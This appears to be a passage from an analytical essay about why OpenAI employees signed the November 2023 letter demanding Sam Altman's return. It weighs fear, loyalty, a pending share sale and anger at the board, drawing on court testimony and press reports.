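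The agreements matter more for what people said after signing the letter. A signatory who left in early 2024 and accepted the terms could not have told a reporter that fear of Altman had made them sign the letter. The lack of such statements before May 2024 is therefore only weak evidence that signatories weren't afraid. It is stronger evidence after that, because OpenAI promised to release former employees from the clauses.

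Some evidence of fear predates the letter. The New Yorker reported that the memos Sutskever compiled about Altman in the autumn of 2023 included photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He sent the memos as disappearing messages. "He was terrified," said a board member who received them. This supports Toner's claim that critics inside the company were scared, although the board member is anonymous and may be one of the directors who fired Altman. Sutskever acted against Altman despite his fear.

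Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked under Altman at OpenAI and since left, wrote publicly under his own name during the crisis that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions", and had treated others worse, including Irving's close friends. The complaint is specific, and Irving is credible and had little to gain by making it. But it is mainly about deception, and people can think their boss is a liar without being afraid of him.

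Current employees could have read Irving's statement by the afternoon of Tuesday 21 November at the latest, when Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI engineer he had hired in 2019, replied to it. Voss (2023) wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again", and added, "I feel safe expressing myself to leadership." Nearly everyone who was going to sign had done so by then, so Irving's post could have affected few signatures, though people who had worked with him may already have known his views.

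Her post is direct evidence that not everyone at OpenAI was afraid. It is weaker evidence of how common fear was, because an employee who felt unsafe is unlikely to have said so under her own name while Altman's return was being negotiated. On the same day, an anonymous group describing themselves as former employees sent the board a letter saying that many of them had kept silent for fear of repercussions. Their identities are hard to verify.

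At almost any company in the S&P 500, a journalist could probably find five or more employees willing to say anonymously that their chief executive scares them. Unless OpenAI had unusually many such employees, their complaints are weak evidence about Altman and even weaker evidence about why 747 people signed the letter. Named witnesses and specific incidents deserve more weight, but so far there are few of either. Toner did not identify anyone Altman had punished.

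### Has any signatory said so?

No signatory appears to have said on the record that they signed because they were afraid of Altman. The three who testified about that week in the Musk trial said they had feared for the company. Campbell's testimony is the most telling because she talked about Microsoft, even though saying she had signed out of fear of Altman would have helped the side that called her.

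Todor Markov, a researcher and one of the first 505 signatories, later left for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 he submitted a declaration in Musk's lawsuit calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the exit agreements. The lie he described came six months after the staff letter, so it cannot explain why he signed. But his declaration and Campbell's testimony show that signatories have been willing to criticise Altman in court under their own names. Neither is reported to have said that Altman frightened them into signing.

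People still working at OpenAI would find it harder to say they had signed out of fear. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees joined two researchers with ties to Google DeepMind in calling for better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They wrote that some of them feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry." All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The appeal came seven months after the staff letter, concerned warnings about AI risk, and did not mention Altman's return. Still, if current employees were reluctant to put their names to a general appeal, few would probably say publicly that they had signed the staff letter because they feared Altman, who still ran the company.

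## Did staff sign from loyalty, for money or in anger at the board?

Hundreds of employees appeared to express admiration for Altman openly during the crisis, but any who feared him had good reason to hide it. Staff may also have signed to protect a share sale that the firing had endangered, or out of anger at how the directors had behaved. Toner's account allows that admiration and money played a part, but in her podcast answer she did not consider that staff might have been angry with the board she sat on.

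### Hearts and identical posts

On the Saturday evening, Altman posted "I love the OpenAI team so much" and employees reposted it, according to a timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI: A Look At Its Unique Culture that Helped It Survive A Crisis*. Employees also quoted one another's posts with heart emojis. Quartz reported that a heart was said to mean the person would follow Altman anywhere. Early on Monday, after Microsoft had announced its new research team, hundreds of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Murati, Lightcap and Kwon all posted it, and Altman replied to most of his former colleagues with a heart, NDTV reported. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) called the posts a "copy-and-paste" rendition of "I'm Spartacus", after the film in which captured rebels each claim to be the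 man the Romans want.

The posts show that much of the staff could organise quickly and wanted the board to notice. They are poor evidence of what anyone thought of Altman, whom the sentence does not mention. An employee worried about the company or furious with the directors could have posted it sincerely, and one who was afraid of Altman also had a reason to post it, since he was reading and answering the posts.

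Murati best illustrates the difficulty. Sutskever testified that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in his memo against Altman came from her. She still posted the sentence, and readers could not have guessed from her post what she had told the board that autumn.

Altman's side was also trying to sway public opinion. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager advising Altman, urged him to wage an aggressive social-media campaign. They did not report that Lehane had any part in the employees' posts, and the employees could easily have copied a slogan without a consultant's advice.

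Quartz reported that staff also refused to join a company-wide meeting with Shear on Sunday. That took more courage than posting a heart, because Shear was now their boss. But it shows only that they rejected the board's choice of chief executive, and they might have rejected any outsider the directors appointed that night.

### What Altman's admirers said

Fortune (2023) called Altman "a popular CEO" on the day of the letter, and a few signatories have explained under their own names why they supported him. Voss wrote about the trust Altman had earned. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest explanation in a long thread on 24 November, three days after the deal.

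Achiam (2023) disclosed that he worked for OpenAI and stood to gain financially from it. In 2019, he wrote, he had strongly opposed selling AI products because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea. He worried for a long time that he had got himself into trouble, but Altman instead asked for his advice. Achiam had since come to believe that releasing ChatGPT had done more good than harm, because it let the public take part in decisions about AI. He was confident that Altman had been "fully candid" with him, though he could see how others might mistake Altman's sympathy with their position for a promise to act on it.

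This is evidence of loyalty, and in the 2020 episode someone criticised Altman to his face without being punished. That does not contradict Toner's claim that Altman retaliated against other people. Achiam was also writing after Altman had won, when praising him carried no risk, though he has kept to his view since. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about Sutskever's deposition, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, quotes Achiam as saying that history will find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". By then Achiam had publicly criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, so he was not defending everything the company did.

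But loyalty was only part of why Achiam signed. When he heard about the firing, he took seriously the possibility that the directors knew of a real problem, and he did not immediately side with Altman. He decided to sign because "The board did not make a case, at all, for their decision." So even this admirer of Altman was waiting to hear from the board, and it might have been able to persuade him on Friday.

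*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay, argues that the staff's response, on its face, makes Altman look like an unusually loved chief executive. It says Toner therefore has to show that staff did not sincerely believe he was the right leader, or explain why they were wrong. It concludes that the motives she listed surely played some part, but that she did not show they made the signatures worthless as a judgement on the firing.

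A third possibility is that staff sincerely preferred Altman to the alternatives they had that Monday. Achiam called Altman "far from perfect" but much better than "the next-most-likely outcomes". An employee could agree with that and still have chosen someone else in calmer circumstances.

Altman has hinted at why he thinks staff signed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said he would be glad to enrich the shareholders, but that the crisis had shown him plainly "what people's priorities were", which had meant a great deal to him (Fortune, 2024). He seems to have meant that staff cared about something other than money, though he did not say what. He dismissed further questions about the five days as a "soap opera". At the Musk trial in May 2026, he explained his own return, telling the jury that he had been so upset that he almost stayed away, but was "willing to run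 back into a burning building to try to save it", as the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported. He was describing a danger to the company, which is closer to what Toner said staff were told than to an explanation based on loyalty.

### The share sale

OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a chance to sell some of their stake in the company. They held rights to part of OpenAI's future profits, which they could not easily sell on their own. In a tender offer, investors led by Thrive Capital were going to buy stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion worth, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information.

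$1 billion split equally among 770 employees is about $1.3 million each. The real average for current staff was probably different, because former employees and outside investors could sell too, and the buyers might have spent more than $1 billion. Individual stakes must also have varied widely.

Suppose an engineer received rights worth $1 million earlier in 2023, when OpenAI was valued at $27 billion. If their value rose in line with the company's, they were worth about $3.2 million at $86 billion. If she sold $1.3 million of them, she would keep $1.9 million on paper. If the investors cancelled the sale, she would lose the $1.3 million in cash, at least for now. If most of her colleagues then left for Microsoft, the rest might be worth very little. Someone with a tenth as much would still have had about $320,000 at stake. The $1 million grant is hypothetical, and the calculation ignores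 tax and any dilution from new shares.

The firing put all this in doubt within a day. Investors had expected to complete the sale as soon as December. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Farrow and Marantz later reported that Thrive had put the deal on hold within hours and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. "We just immediately went to war," said Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, who had known Altman for years. Once Altman was back, a person familiar with the matter told The Information that the sale was on track again.

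Thrive's condition gave employees who wanted to sell their shares a financial reason to want Altman in particular. Otherwise they would have needed only a healthy company, and might have accepted any competent chief executive. An employee who thought OpenAI would do perfectly well under Shear could still have wanted Altman back before the sale fell through. For that employee, the choice between Altman and a serious loss was real, even if the company's survival never depended on him.

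It is unclear how many employees knew about the condition. Farrow and Marantz reported more than two years later that Thrive "suggested" it, but they did not say to whom. Staff could at least read in the press that the sale was in jeopardy.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* makes a broader version of the money argument. It says the firing forced OpenAI to choose between its original cautious mission and being an ordinary venture-backed start-up, and that the vast majority of staff preferred the start-up, partly because their equity in it would be worth millions. This is plausible, but the article infers the preference from the threat to quit, and people who feared the company would collapse or were angry with the board would have made the same threat.

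Sutskever is the only signatory known to have answered a question about this under oath. He said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that Saturday. His lawyer told him not to say what the equity was worth. Sutskever was a co-founder who had just voted for the firing, so we can infer little from his answer about engineers with ordinary financial worries.

Toner said that "in some cases" people were about to make a lot of money, so she and Platformer disagree mainly about how many people the money motivated. Thrive's condition strengthens her account in one respect, since it gave staff a concrete reason to believe that only Altman's return would be enough. It also makes her account less flattering to staff, because an employee who signed to protect a payout had not necessarily misunderstood anything.

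### A firing without an explanation

Some of the anger at the directors in the staff letter was well founded. WilmerHale later found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience. These faults in the process do not mean that the directors were wrong about Altman, and WilmerHale concluded that their public statement had given their reasons accurately. But the statement was so brief that staff could not tell what Altman was supposed to have done.

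Employees were angry about more than the lack of detail in the board's explanation. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote on 21 November of "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions", in a post quoted by Reason (2023). He contrasted the board with the "benevolence of Microsoft". He objected to a nonprofit's power to overrule the company, so a better-written press release would probably not have satisfied him.

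The remark that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" must have made such views more common. Toner explained it in a Wall Street Journal interview that December. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023) reported her saying that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. Toner regarded this as an "intimidation tactic". According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, her point was that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition require the for-profit arm.

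Sutskever said executives made the argument about collapse at a meeting with the board. The two accounts are compatible if the lawyer was at that meeting, but neither witness is reported to have said so. Toner's principle was well supported, because OpenAI's founders had set up the board to put humanity's safety above the company's success and even its survival. Sutskever, who disagreed with her at the time, said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right.

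But employees read the remark in the letter, which left out the lawyer's threat and Toner's reasoning. To someone who had spent years building OpenAI's products, it sounded as though a director did not mind losing those products. Her words could have that effect even if she cared about the company, and the board apparently did nothing to put them in context before nearly everyone had signed.

It has since become clearer why the directors stayed so quiet. They issued their first statement on the advice of lawyers. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz summarises Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal and writes that the directors kept silent largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their information. Yet when they asked her to replace Altman, they did not tell even her why they had fired him. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her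 own conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. Employees therefore did not hear the case against Altman from the board or from Murati, the interim chief executive, who had helped to make it.

Mowshowitz argues in his post on the deposition that the firing would have succeeded if Sutskever and Murati had been open about their reasons from the start. Nobody can test that, but Achiam's thread gives it some support, since he was prepared to believe the board at first. He later said that the directors had meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized". He thought their decision was wrong but not obviously unreasonable, and that even if they had been right to fire Altman, they owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only its employees.

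Toner responded to this kind of criticism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recorded in September 2025. She said she could not give "a fully satisfactory account" of the board's decisions, partly because of confidentiality and partly because they had depended on so many small judgements about particular people. She said the directors had considered nearly every step that critics thought they should have taken, and had good reasons for not taking it. She added that many people in and around OpenAI were vulnerable to losing their reputation in Silicon Valley, whereas she had a career in Washington. This may help to explain why others did not speak up. Her response does not answer Achiam, because she asks people to trust that the board had good reasons without hearing them, as the old board had asked its staff to do.

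The directors' refusal to explain themselves also meant that staff had to rely on Altman, Brockman and the executives to learn what was happening. If those people did tell employees that only Altman's return could save OpenAI, the board's silence left that claim almost unchallenged. The same silence would then have caused both the staff's anger at the directors and their belief that they had only two options.

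### Telling the motives apart

Nobody appears to have surveyed the signatories, so how much loyalty, money and anger each contributed is unknown. Anger at the board is not enough to explain a signature, because someone could want the directors to resign without wanting Altman back. Aschenbrenner and Leike both thought the directors should go, but neither man's name was on the last leaked copy of the letter. Staff who signed in anger must also have wanted Altman back, or at least not minded his return.

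Staff did not always sign out of affection for Altman, as the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Campbell shows. Semafor reported that a week after his return, some staff were still uneasy about how little they knew of why the board had fired him, and that a number had begun looking for jobs at competing AI companies even after it was clear he was coming back. People devoted to Altman would have had little reason to look for work elsewhere.

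Money is the hardest motive to isolate, because staff worried about money and staff worried about the team made the same demand. OpenAI could compare the size of people's stakes with how early they signed, but no such comparison is public. Even that comparison might not settle much, because all but 23 employees had signed by Monday night. If more than a few dozen employees had joined too recently to sell any shares, most of them must have signed without expecting a payout from the share sale.

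Signatories' later behaviour is only slightly more informative. The sale was due to close in December 2023, but according to the unofficial tally few of the early signatories had left by the following September, so most did not just take the money and leave. They may have stayed because they liked working for Altman or because they were waiting for the next sale.
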